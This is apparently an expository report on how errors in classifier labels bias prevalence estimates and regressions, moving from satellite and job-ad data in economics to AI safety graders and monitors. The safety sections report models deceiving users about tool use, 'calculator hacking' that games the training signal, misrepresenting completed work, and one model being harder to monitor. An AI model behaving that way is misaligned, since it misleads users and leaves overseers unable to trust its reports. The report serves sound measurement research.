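# Correcting errors in AI-generated labels: from satellite and text data in economics to AI safety monitoring

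## How classifiers stand in for measurements, and how they err

An imputed label is a value that a model assigns to a record in place of a direct measurement. For example, a model might estimate households' wealth from a satellite image of their village, or label a job advertisement by whether the job allows remote work. Economists have come to rely on such labels as deep neural networks (models with many layers of learned weights, fitted to examples) have become good at handling images and text. The models make mistakes, and economists compute averages and regressions from the labels. Researchers have therefore studied how the mistakes affect statistical results and how to correct for them. AI developers now have much the same problem, because they use models to label how people use their products and how those products behave, and then publish the rates.

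### Why economists impute variables

Researchers usually use classifiers to save money. *Deep Learning for Economists* (Dell, 2024), a review of the methods, treats imputation as a missing-data problem. The variable an economist wants is in the text or image, but paying people to extract it from millions of records would be prohibitively expensive. A network extracts it instead, and the result enters a later analysis as an outcome, an explanatory variable or a control. Dell restricts the review to features that people are likely to agree on when they look. This condition is stricter than it sounds. In one of Dell's own tasks, labelling old newspaper articles as being about crime or not, the annotators disagreed over whether Watergate counted.

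Poverty in Africa is expensive to measure. *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty* (Jean, Burke and colleagues, 2016) reports that between 2000 and 2010, 14 African countries ran no survey that could support a nationally representative poverty figure, and another 25 ran only one. Closing such gaps with more household surveys might cost hundreds of billions of dollars worldwide. Satellite images are cheap, but a single survey covers only hundreds of locations, far too few to train a deep network from scratch.

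Jean and colleagues got around this in three steps. They started with a network already trained to sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories. They then retrained it to predict how bright a place is at night from a daytime satellite image of it. Night-light data cover the whole globe, and a network that learns to predict them also learns to pick out roads, urban areas and farmland. Night light is itself a poor measure of poverty, because places near or below the poverty line are almost uniformly dark. In the last step, the only one that used data on poverty, they fitted a ridge regression (a linear regression that penalises large coefficients to guard against fitting noise) to predict survey averages for village-sized clusters of households from the network's numerical summary of each image.

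The predictions explained 37 to 55 percent of the variation in household consumption across clusters in four countries, and 55 to 75 percent of the variation in an index of household assets in five. Some of the variation went unexplained because the survey agencies had shifted each cluster's coordinates by up to 10 km to protect respondents' privacy. The evidence supported using the predictions to compare villages, but Jean and colleagues could not test whether the method tracks changes in one place over time, or differences between households in the same village.

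Researchers have since begun using the predictions as data. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a survey of the field, describes later work in which researchers trained a network on daytime images to predict village wealth, then estimated the effect of a policy on the predicted values. Any error in the predictions can then end up in the estimated effect.

The text example is closer to what AI developers do. In *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026) measured what share of nearly 600 million job advertisements from five countries offer at least one remote day a week. They cut the advertisements into short passages and had three people label each of 10,000 passages, which gave 30,000 human labels. They then trained DistilBERT, a small open language model, further on the wording of job advertisements and fitted it to part of the human labels. The model gives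 each passage a score between 0 and 1, and an advertisement counts as remote if any of its passages scores above 0.5. On passages held back from training, the model matched the human readers 98 percent of the time.

Running it costs $2.80 per million passages, against $1,350 for GPT-5.5, a much larger general-purpose model that did about as well on the same test. Other researchers have used the resulting series to study wages, fertility and the founding of new businesses. Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out in *Measurement in the Age of AI* that at such prices, when an off-the-shelf model performs well enough, a researcher can build many versions of the same variable, and the versions may give different answers.

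### The same problem in AI safety

Counts of misuse in conversation logs are one such safety quantity. Anthropic made 15,079 reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026. Most of these reports were about files that matched known abuse material, but 2,018 came from a machine-learning classifier that looks for new material. The classifier's misses and false positives affect that part of the count.

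Classifiers are also used to measure how often AI models misbehave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving the user about tool use, across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 assigned all the labels, using a fixed prompt for each category. The paper describes the reported rates as outputs of measurement procedures that "have been validated but may be imperfect". Counts of AI incidents also rely on a classifier when a model decides which news reports describe one.

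All of these are yes-or-no labels on text, as in the remote-work case, and the thing of interest is usually rare, so small error rates matter a great deal.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has a log of one million conversations, of which 1,000 are misuse. Nobody knows that number, but the developer has a classifier that flags 90 percent of the misuse and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other conversations.

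| | Misuse | Not misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The columns of the table depend on a reference label, the value from the measurement we would use on every record if we could afford to. For household wealth that is a field survey, and for a conversation it is probably a careful reading by an expert. Dell and Rambachan also count scientific instruments and administrative records as possible sources, and they ask for an explicit criterion that others can inspect and dispute.

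Prevalence is the share of records that truly have the property, here 0.1 percent. Apparent prevalence is the share that the classifier flags, here 1.089 percent. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (90 percent; machine-learning papers call it recall), and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged (99 percent). These quantities fit together in one formula:

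apparent prevalence = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

With the numbers above, the flagged share is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.01089. A developer who published this share as the misuse rate would overstate misuse almost elevenfold. Most of the flagged share comes from the second term, because the 1 percent false positive rate applies to 999,000 conversations, while the 90 percent detection rate applies to only 1,000.

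Precision is the share of flagged records that are true cases. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8 percent. The classifier still labels 99 percent of all conversations correctly, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.9 percent of the time. This is why Dell advises against judging classifiers by accuracy when one class is much larger than the other.

Precision also changes with prevalence, even when the classifier stays the same. Hansen and colleagues tested the remote-work model on a sample they had deliberately filled with passages likely to mention remote work. In that sample, 29 percent of the labelled passages were positive, and precision was 0.97. They then recalculated precision for the full collection, where they put the share of positive passages at 2.27 percent. With sensitivity and specificity held fixed, precision fell to 0.63.

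Even the precision of 0.63 is only a rough figure. Hansen and colleagues used the share of passages the model flagged, 2.27 percent, as the true prevalence, but it is only the apparent prevalence. If 2.27 percent of passages were truly positive, a model with those error rates would have flagged about 3.5 percent. So either fewer passages are truly positive, which would push precision below 0.63, or the model makes fewer false flags on ordinary passages than on the test sample. The second explanation is quite plausible, since a quarter of the test sample consisted of phrases chosen to confuse a classifier, such as "nursing home".

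Some real graders have a higher specificity than the 99 percent in the invented example. Williams and colleagues measured a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 conversations for "calculator hacking" (a way of gaming the training signal) after the release of GPT-5.4. Even if every flag was false, the grader's specificity on that traffic was at least about 99.96 percent. That is very good, but we still can't tell from it how many of the 35 flags per 100,000 conversations were correct.

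### Why a wrong yes-or-no label is never classical error

Most textbook treatments of measurement error begin with classical error, which is random, averages zero, and is unrelated to the true value and to every other variable. Economists like this case because its consequences are mild and predictable. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) describes them for linear regression. Classical error in the outcome makes the estimates noisier without biasing them. Classical error in an explanatory variable pulls the estimated slope towards zero, by an amount that depends on the variance of the error relative to the variance of the true value.

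Errors in yes-or-no labels cannot meet the classical definition, which does not allow the error to depend on the true value. If we code the truth as 1 or 0 and define the error as the label minus the truth, the error is 0 or −1 when the truth is 1, and 0 or +1 when the truth is 0. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on the true value. *Causal Inference with a Hidden Treatment* (2024) notes the one exception, a label that is never wrong.

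In the running example the average error is −0.1 among misuse conversations and +0.01 among the rest. Yanagi (2018), in *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment*, gives the general formula. Let m₁ be the chance of missing a true case (1 − sensitivity), m₀ the chance of flagging a non-case (1 − specificity) and p the prevalence. Then

covariance of error and truth = −(m₀ + m₁) × p × (1 − p)

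This is negative whenever the classifier makes any mistakes at all and both kinds of record exist.

The errors also usually don't average to zero. That would require equal numbers of false flags and misses, which in the running example would take a specificity of about 99.99 percent. *The neglected problem of measurement error in categorical data* (1985) warned sociologists that the resulting bias is often so large that a 95 percent confidence interval has almost no chance of containing the true mean. In our example, with a million conversations, the usual interval around the apparent prevalence runs from about 1.07 to 1.11 percent, while the true prevalence is 0.1 percent. Collecting more conversations would narrow the interval but not correct the bias.

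The argument about yes-or-no labels doesn't apply to predictions on a continuous scale, like the wealth estimates, but their errors usually aren't classical either. A least-squares regression that explains 75 percent of the variation produces predictions that vary less than the truth does. A village 100 points above the average on the asset index will get a prediction only about 75 points above it, on average, and poor villages will look richer than they are. Dell and Rambachan write, "Errors are unlikely to be classical." They attribute this to the network's architecture, the mix of its training data and details of how the researcher sets it up, as well as to yes-or-no labels.

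### When the error differs between groups

Error is differential if, at a given true value, it varies with another variable in the analysis, such as region or model version. Non-classical error can still be non-differential if it behaves the same way across these variables. *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (2018) defines error as non-differential if, once the true value and the measured background variables are known, knowing an observation's group does not help predict its label.

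Hansen and colleagues found a clear case of differential error when they compared their language model with the older keyword search. After early 2020, many job advertisements gained a field asking whether the job allowed work from home, and often the answer was no. A keyword search counts those advertisements as remote even when the answer is no, so its false positives jumped just as remote work was rising. The keyword search put the largest increase in remote work between 2019 and 2022 in food preparation and serving, while the language model put it in computing and mathematics, a much more plausible result.

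The running example shows why this matters for trends. Suppose misuse doubles from one month to the next, from 1,000 conversations to 2,000, and the classifier's error rates stay the same. Flags rise by 890, and apparent prevalence goes from 1.089 to 1.178 percent. The increase in percentage points is only slightly too small (0.089 instead of 0.1), but apparent prevalence rises by only 8 percent when misuse has doubled. Now suppose misuse does not change, but specificity falls from 99 to 98.9 percent because users have started to write about different things. Few developers would notice such a small change in specificity, yet flags rise by 999, which is more than they rose when misuse doubled.

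### What the labels are for

How much these errors matter depends on how the labels are used. An estimate of a level, such as the share of conversations that are misuse, is accurate only if the false flags and misses cancel out, or if the researcher knows both well enough to correct for them. A comparison between groups or periods is less affected by a constant error, particularly if it only requires a difference in percentage points, but error that differs between those groups or periods can bias it.

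Whether a classifier is accurate enough to act on single cases depends on the action. A developer who sends flagged conversations to human reviewers may be satisfied with the classifier in the example, because the reviewers see 90 percent of the misuse by reading about 1 percent of the log, or roughly twelve conversations for each real case. Suspending accounts automatically would be indefensible, since only 8 percent of the flagged conversations are real misuse. The economists' corrections repair averages and differences, not individual labels, so a corrected misuse rate of 0.1 percent would still leave the reviewers with 10,890 conversations to read. From here on, this report therefore covers levels and comparisons.

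## The case for using the labels without correction

Developers often publish the rate their classifier gives without correcting it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes this as common practice when one language model grades another's output. One reasonable defence is that developers mostly want to know whether things are getting better or worse, for example whether a new model deceives users more than the last one did. If the same classifier labels everything with the same prompt, its mistakes should affect both sides of the comparison equally. The comparison would then still show the direction of change, just as a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows whether its owner is losing weight.

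Uncorrected labels are also cheap and quick to produce. Even *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), which argues for correction, describes language models as a low-cost and scalable alternative to human evaluation. Correction adds back some of the cost because people have to read a sample of the records. A fixed prompt also makes the results reproducible, because a developer can run it over an old log next year and get nearly the same number, whereas a new panel of human readers would use its own judgement.

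Correction can also make results worse. It usually requires an estimate of the classifier's error rates, which people may measure once and reuse where the rates differ. Fiedler simulated a judge that grades two models and is better at grading one than the other. When this gap was large and the correction applied one model's error rates to both, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one. On real biology questions, one such correction ranked the better model below the worse one with high confidence.

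Better classifiers may need less correction. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried to remove judges' preference for long or well-formatted answers. Of the fifteen judges they tested, the correction helped five cheap ones considerably and made no difference to the frontier models. But they were ranking answers, so the result may not apply to estimating how often a rare event happens. When events are rare, most of the cases that even a very good classifier flags can be false positives.

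### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from deployment simulation, the method that Williams and colleagues used to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. They take real conversations with the current model, pick an eligible user message at random, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. A GPT-5 grader checks that reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 are disallowed content and nine are misalignment or awareness of being tested. The share of replies flagged is the forecast. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real traffic and compare the two rates. They don't correct either rate for the graders' errors.

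About 700,000 of the 1.3 million conversations came from GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 from each of three earlier models. The sample excluded conversations with business customers, conversations with attached files, and conversations with users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The running costs are low because, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the developer builds the infrastructure once and then reuses the conversations and the graders.

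Across 60 pairs of category and model, the forecast and realised rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the rates vary so widely that any forecast that separates common categories from rare ones will correlate well with the outcome. Under GPT-5.4, the rates ran from 2.2 per 100,000 replies for awareness of being tested to 322.3 for fabricated facts. Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue.

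They had registered that comparison in advance. Their first hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less.

The simulation looks stronger on the direction of change. It got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), compared with seven (54 percent) for OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These 13 cases cover only disallowed content, and only changes in the real rate by a factor of at least 1.5. Three of the existing tests' six misses were ties on extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt, and ties counted as misses. Without those three cases, the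 simulation got nine of ten right and the existing tests got seven. Over all 27 cases, including the small changes, the simulation got 20 right and the existing tests got 16.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the graders later found 35.2, or 21 times as many. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have given a forecast that was too low by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues attribute the miss mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, which is a problem with the simulation and not with using a fixed grader.

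### What the agreement shows

None of these results tests the graders' accuracy. The paper's appendices cover the preregistration, data and category definitions but don't compare the graders' labels with human ones. Williams and colleagues write that they reused graders OpenAI had validated for its system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), citing the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In that card, OpenAI reports that a monitor for deception had a precision of 81 percent and a sensitivity of 84 percent on an internal set of conversations. A separate grader for factual errors agreed with human checkers 75 percent of the time. The card can't include a validation of a grader for calculator hacking, because it dates from August 2025, before calculator hacking had appeared.

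The card gives no false positive rate for real traffic, and one cannot be calculated from the precision figure alone. If half of the internal test set was deceptive, 81 percent precision would mean that the monitor wrongly flagged about 20 percent of the honest conversations. On real traffic, it flagged only 2.1 percent of all the GPT-5 thinking model's responses. So the honest conversations in the test set were either much harder to judge than ordinary ones, or outnumbered the deceptive ones by at least nine to one. Even if the 84 percent sensitivity carries over to real traffic, the true rate of deception there could be anywhere from zero to 2.5 percent.

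A good forecast does not narrow this range, because the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome. In the running example, a perfect simulation would predict a misuse rate of 1.089 percent, the classifier would find 1.089 percent after release, and both numbers would be eleven times too high. A grader that flagged every reply containing the word "certainly" could also produce a matching forecast and outcome, as long as the model used the word equally often in simulation and in production. A match does show that the procedure is reproducible on new conversations, which any comparison over time requires.

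Some evidence also suggests that the results don't depend on one particular grader. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. A judge from the GPT-5 family decided whether each answer contained anything misaligned. When they replaced that judge with o3, an older OpenAI model, only five of the 105 pairs of models changed order. However, both judges come from OpenAI, and Sheahan and Carroll raise the worry that an OpenAI judge is "marking its own homework".

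Sheahan and Carroll's ranking also nearly matched one from Petri for the 11 models in both rankings. Petri is Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll again caution that both methods may mostly measure how good a model is in general, in which case the agreement between them is weak evidence about the dangerous behaviour that Petri targets.

### Differences survive constant errors, but ratios may not

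Suppose that the defence's main assumption is true and the error rates really are the same on both sides of a comparison. Write f for the false positive rate (1 − specificity) and p for prevalence. The formula for apparent prevalence then rearranges to

apparent prevalence = f + J × p, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

J, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags at random. It is 0.89 in the running example, while one of the judges in Fiedler's biology test scored 0.09 on one model's answers. The formula describes a straight line: the classifier flags a share f of conversations when there is no misuse, and each additional percentage point of misuse raises the share flagged by J percentage points.

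Now compare two months with prevalences p₁ and p₂. The floor f is the same in both, so it disappears when we subtract:

change in apparent prevalence = J × (p₂ − p₁)

This is why the doubling of misuse in the running example was measured as 0.089 percentage points instead of 0.1. The bathroom scale argument therefore works quite well for differences. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI-generated drug candidates, derives the same result for a classifier that sorts molecules.

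In a ratio, the floor stays on both the top and the bottom:

ratio of apparent prevalences = (f + J × p₂) / (f + J × p₁)

To see how much of a percentage change gets through, divide the change in apparent prevalence by its starting value:

percentage change in flags = [J × p₁ / (f + J × p₁)] × percentage change in prevalence

In the running example, the factor in square brackets is 0.089 / 1.089, which is why flags rose by only 8 percent when misuse doubled. When false positives are rare among non-cases, this factor is almost equal to the classifier's precision. So if 8 percent of the flags are correct, about 8 percent of any percentage change in misuse will show up in the number of flags. Similarly, the bathroom scale, which is two kilograms out, will give practically the same reading for two letters even if one is twice as heavy as the other.

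The severity of this problem depends mostly on specificity. The table shows the effect of specificity when misuse doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent and sensitivity stays at 90 percent.

| Specificity | Flagged share before | Flagged share after | Rise in percentage points | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.089% | 1.178% | 0.089 | 8 |
| 99.9% | 0.190% | 0.280% | 0.090 | 47 |
| 99.99% | 0.100% | 0.190% | 0.090 | 90 |
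| 100% | 0.090% | 0.180% | 0.090 | 100 |

The difference hardly changes from row to row, while the percentage rise goes from close to zero to exactly right. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) finds the same pattern for levels in simulations of medical testing, where specificity accounts for nearly all of the gap between the observed and true rates at very low prevalence. In the last row there are no false positives, and the missed cases cancel out of the ratio. *Identification of vaccine effects when exposure status is unknown* (2021) describes this as a well-known result in epidemiology. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the ratio is unbiased even though the difference is too small.

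This affects how to interpret the deployment simulation, because Williams and colleagues measure both changes and forecasting errors as ratios. With a classifier like the one in the running example, a true doubling would appear as a 1.08-fold increase, and the category would be grouped with those that had changed little. Forecasting errors shrink in the same way, so if the graders have a common false positive rate, the true rates differ from the forecasts by more than the reported median factor of 1.5.

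The published rates allow a partial check on the false positive rate, f. Apparent prevalence can't fall below f, so if error rates are constant, the lowest rate a grader has produced is an upper limit on f. For calculator hacking, that limit is 1.7 per 100,000, from the simulation. At most 1.7 of the 35.2 flags per 100,000 in production would then be false, so the simulation's worst forecast is some evidence that the grader works. The evidence is weaker if the simulated model used its browser less than the real one, because the grader would then have had fewer replies to flag wrongly. For misrepresenting completed work, the check is uninformative. The rate was 256.0 under GPT-5.2 and 259.1 under GPT-5.4, with a forecast of 281.2, and a grader whose flags were nearly all false could have produced those numbers.

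### When uncorrected labels are good enough

If error rates are constant and J is above zero, the expected share of conversations flagged rises and falls with the true rate of misuse. A developer who only wants to know whether misuse rose or fell therefore needs no correction, but may need a lot of data, because false flags add noise. With 100,000 conversations a month, a doubling of misuse raises the expected number of flags from 1,089 to 1,178. The standard error of that difference is about 47, so the rise would typically just miss the usual threshold for significance. Without false flags, the expected count would go from 90 to 180, which is a clear rise. With a million conversations a month, the doubling is clear even with the false flags.

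Uncorrected labels are also good enough for an alarm that should go off only when something gets much worse. This is roughly how OpenAI first used the simulated rates before a release. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes them as primarily a check for concerning regressions, which would have led to further investigation. Such an alarm is better set in percentage points than as a ratio. If it stays silent, a developer may take this as proof that any increase is below some limit, but *Beyond survivorship bias* warns that misclassification makes such limits too easy to pass. Dividing the observed change by J fixes this for differences, and in the running example it increases the change by only about 12 percent.

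The ratio of two uncorrected rates can serve as a minimum for the true ratio. OpenAI's deception monitor flagged 4.8 percent of responses from o3 and 2.1 percent from GPT-5's thinking model, a 2.3-fold reduction. If the monitor's error rates were the same for both models, the true reduction was at least that large, so reporting it without correction doesn't exaggerate the improvement. With a sensitivity of 84 percent and a specificity of, say, 98.5 percent, the true rates would be 4.0 and 0.7 percent, a more than fivefold reduction.

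Uncorrected labels are not good enough for estimating how common something is, such as claiming that fewer than one conversation in a thousand is misuse, unless the developer knows that the false positive rate is far below the rate it reports. They can also bias regressions that use them as variables.

This argument depends on error rates staying the same, and OpenAI has had reason to doubt that they do. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports more fabricated facts for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4 in a simulation. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations was creating false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models. If so, the false positives would not cancel out, and the difference in their rates would become part of the measured difference between the models. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for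 more serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks. But OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor than Sol, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

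## What uncorrected labels did to economic estimates

Economists mostly use imputed labels in regressions. A regression estimates a slope, or coefficient, which is the average change in an outcome when an explanatory variable rises by one unit. Comparing the flagged share in two months is a simple regression, with the flag as the outcome and the month as the explanatory variable. A constant error did little harm to that comparison because it was in the outcome, but the same error can do far more harm in an explanatory variable.

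### How errors change a slope

Suppose the true relationship is y = α + βx + ε, where β is the slope a researcher wants and ε is everything else that affects y. Proctor, Carleton and Sum (2026), in *Parameter recovery using remotely sensed variables*, work out what happens when a satellite-based prediction stands in for y or for x. They assume that the prediction is a shifted and scaled version of the truth, plus a remainder u:

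predicted value = θ + λ × true value + u

The shift θ has no effect on the slope. The scale λ is below 1 when the model pulls its predictions towards the mean. The remainder u averages zero and is uncorrelated with the true value of its own variable. In the classical case, λ is 1 and u is also unrelated to the other variable.

The slope of a simple regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the explanatory one. With an imputed outcome, the covariance with x is λ times the true covariance, plus any covariance between x and u. Dividing by the variance of x gives

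slope with an imputed outcome = λ × β + cov(x, u) / var(x)

With an imputed explanatory variable, the prediction also enters the variance in the denominator:

slope with an imputed explanatory variable = [λ × var(x) × β + cov(y, u)] / [λ² × var(x) + var(u)]

Random noise alone (λ = 1 and both covariances zero) biases the slope only when the explanatory variable is imputed. It then multiplies the slope by var(x) / [var(x) + var(u)], so noise with half the variance of the true values cuts the slope by a third.

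Pulling predictions towards the mean biases the slope in opposite directions, depending on which variable is imputed. If it is the outcome, the slope shrinks by the factor λ. If it is an explanatory variable and the predictions have no noise, the slope is inflated by 1/λ, because the same change in y now goes with a smaller change in the predicted x. Noise in the predicted x can offset this inflation, and does so exactly when the predictions come from a least-squares fit and their errors are non-differential. If such a fit explains 75 percent of the variation in village wealth, λ is 0.75, and a policy's estimated effect on wealth will be a quarter too small. A regression that uses predicted wealth to explain something else will still give the correct slope.

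Differential error adds the covariance terms. These can have either sign, and they don't disappear when β is zero, so they can produce a nonzero estimate where no effect exists.

Proctor and colleagues give the example of a researcher who uses satellite predictions of forest cover to estimate how roads affect forests. If the training images contained few rural roads running through dense forest, the model may have learned to predict low forest cover near any road. Its errors are then negative where there are more roads, so cov(x, u) is negative and the regression overstates how much forest roads destroy. It would show some loss even if roads had no effect.

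A randomised experiment does not prevent this bias. In another of their examples, researchers give livestock to randomly chosen households and use satellite predictions of earnings as the outcome. The model may have learned that places with more grazing are richer, partly because richer people buy more animals. If so, it will predict higher earnings for the households that received animals, whether or not they earn more.

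Adding control variables may not help either. The formulas then apply to the variation that remains after controlling for them, and errors can make up a larger share of that variation than of the original variation.

### When the explanatory variable is a yes-or-no label

For a yes-or-no label, λ is Youden's index, J, and θ is the false positive rate. When errors are non-differential and the label is the outcome, the estimated slope is therefore J times the true slope. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* gives the same result for effects on the probability of a "yes", and credits it to 1998 work by Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton. In the running example J is 0.89, so an estimated effect on misuse is 11 percent too small.

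The result for a label used as an explanatory variable goes back to Aigner (1973), in *Regression with a binary independent variable subject to errors of observation*. The regression compares the average outcome of flagged and unflagged records, and both groups are mixtures. Call the average outcome μ₁ for true cases and μ₀ for non-cases. Negative predictive value, or NPV, is the share of unflagged records that are non-cases. If the errors are non-differential, then

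average among flagged records = precision × μ₁ + (1 − precision) × μ₀

average among unflagged records = (1 − NPV) × μ₁ + NPV × μ₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

difference = (precision + NPV − 1) × (μ₁ − μ₀)

In the running example, precision is 0.083 and NPV is 0.9999, so the factor is 0.083 and the estimate is about a twelfth of the true effect. The same classifier shrank the estimate by only 11 percent when its labels were the outcome. The loss is larger here because 92 percent of the conversations it flags are not misuse, so the flagged group looks much like everyone else.

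A researcher who knew the factor could divide by it, as long as the errors were non-differential. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a case where they were not. Farahat regressed pay on labels from a seven-billion-parameter language model, which had classified 35,618 LinkedIn job postings as remote or not. Remote jobs appeared to pay about 9 percent more than comparable on-site jobs. The gap rose to about 15 percent after a correction based on a sample of postings that Farahat and an AI assistant had read.

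Most researchers validate a label by reading some of the flagged records, which would not have caught this problem because nearly all of this model's flags were right. But the model missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and among similar postings, the ones it missed paid about 8 percent more than the ones it caught. It tended to miss postings that mentioned remote work once, deep in a long text, and long postings are more often for well-paid jobs. The errors therefore moved well-paid remote jobs from the flagged group to the comparison group. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, the bias fell by two thirds.

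Label errors can also push an estimate away from zero. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, point out that non-differential errors always bias the estimate toward zero only when the regression has one explanatory variable. With several explanatory variables, or in a non-linear model such as logistic regression, even these errors can exaggerate an estimate.

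Their own example is close to safety monitoring. They took 448,000 news-site comments that people had already rated for toxicity and labeled them with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's sister company Jigsaw. Perspective's labels matched the human ratings 92 percent of the time, but it was more likely to wrongly flag comments that disclosed the writer's race or ethnicity. When Perspective's labels were the outcome, comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, a relationship that did not appear with the human ratings. When the labels were an explanatory variable, the regression did not detect a relationship between likes and identity disclosure that did appear with the human ratings.

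### How large the errors were in satellite data

The formulas don't show how serious the problem is in practice, so Proctor and colleagues tested it on a dataset with both satellite predictions and ground truth for six variables: forest cover, population density, night light, household income, elevation and road length. They added temperature and rainfall, took 40,000 one-kilometre squares across the United States, and regressed the variables on each other in pairs. The relationship was statistically significant in the ground truth for 40 pairs. They then replaced one variable in each of these pairs with its satellite prediction and compared the slopes, repeating this on 100 resampled versions of the data.

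The median error in the slope was 23 percent when the explanatory variable came from satellites and 10 percent when the outcome did. For a few pairs, the error was more than 100 percent. The slope had the right sign 99 percent of the time. On average, fewer than a quarter of the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the ground-truth slope, partly because each regression used 28,000 squares, which made the intervals very narrow. The same bias would often have gone unnoticed in a small study, where the intervals would be wider.

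Most of the bias came from differential error. Shrinkage towards the mean was also common, with λ between 0.47 for income and 0.9 for forest cover. But when Proctor and colleagues predicted the bias from noise and shrinkage alone, they explained very little of the variation in bias between pairs, whereas adding differential error explained nearly all of it. Dividing an estimate by a single number is therefore unlikely to correct it.

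They also reanalysed four economic papers. The table shows the estimated effects, in each paper's own units.

| Effect | Variable from satellites | Uncorrected | Better measurement | After multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US emissions programme on air pollution | Outcome | −0.52 | −1.03 | −0.82 |
| Brazilian blacklist on deforestation | Outcome | −0.50 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Electricity on wealth in Uganda | Outcome | 0.23 | none | 0.41 |
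| Air pollution on cricket scoring | Explanatory variable | 0.0041 | none | 0.0021 |

Proctor and colleagues summarise the uncorrected estimates as ranging from 50 percent too low to 80 percent too high compared with ground truth. Their results support the 50 percent figure but not the 80 percent one. Only two of the papers have a better measurement to compare with, and their estimates are 50 percent too low and 26 percent too high. The 80 percent figure seems to be how much correction raised the Ugandan estimate. If the correction is right, the uncorrected estimate was too low, not too high.

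The pollution study's published estimate of −1.03 used data from ground monitors. Proctor and colleagues examined what the study would have found with satellite data instead. They estimated λ at 0.43 and the differential term at −0.13, so the formula gives 0.43 × (−1.03) − 0.13, or about −0.57. This is close to the −0.52 they got from the satellite data.

In Brazil, the error came from people reacting to the measurement. The government put municipalities with heavy deforestation on a blacklist and monitored them with a satellite system that could not detect clearings smaller than 6.25 hectares. Baragwanath and Shinde found that landholders in blacklisted municipalities responded by clearing smaller patches. The government's data therefore missed more deforestation in those municipalities than elsewhere, which made the policy look more effective than it was. Using a finer satellite measure,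 listed in the table as the better measurement, reduced the estimated effect by a fifth.

### How multiple imputation works

Proctor and colleagues corrected the estimates with multiple imputation, a method that statisticians developed for surveys in which some people don't answer. It treats the true value as missing wherever only a prediction is available. The researcher needs a validation sample, a set of records with both the prediction and the true value, and proceeds as follows when the explanatory variable x is the imputed one:

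1. In the validation sample, regress the true x on the predicted x and on the outcome y.
2. Draw many plausible sets of coefficients from that regression, reflecting how uncertain it is. Use each set to fill in x for all the other records, adding random noise about as large as the regression's own errors.
3. Run the regression of interest on each completed dataset.
4. Average the slopes. For the variance, take the average variance within the datasets and add the variance of the slopes between them, plus a small adjustment for the limited number of datasets.

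Including y in step 1 allows the method to correct differential error. If the predicted x is too low wherever y is high, the regression in step 1 captures that pattern and step 2 corrects for it. Without the noise in step 2, the filled-in values would vary less than real ones do. Step 4 carries the uncertainty about the correction into the final estimate. A researcher who filled in each value only once would ignore that uncertainty.

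With 12,000 squares in the validation sample, multiple imputation reduced the median bias to 2 percent for both outcomes and explanatory variables, and more than 90 percent of the confidence intervals contained the ground-truth slope. With only 180 squares, the median bias was 13 percent. That was still an improvement for explanatory variables, but for outcomes the method did worse than no correction until the sample had about 500 squares.

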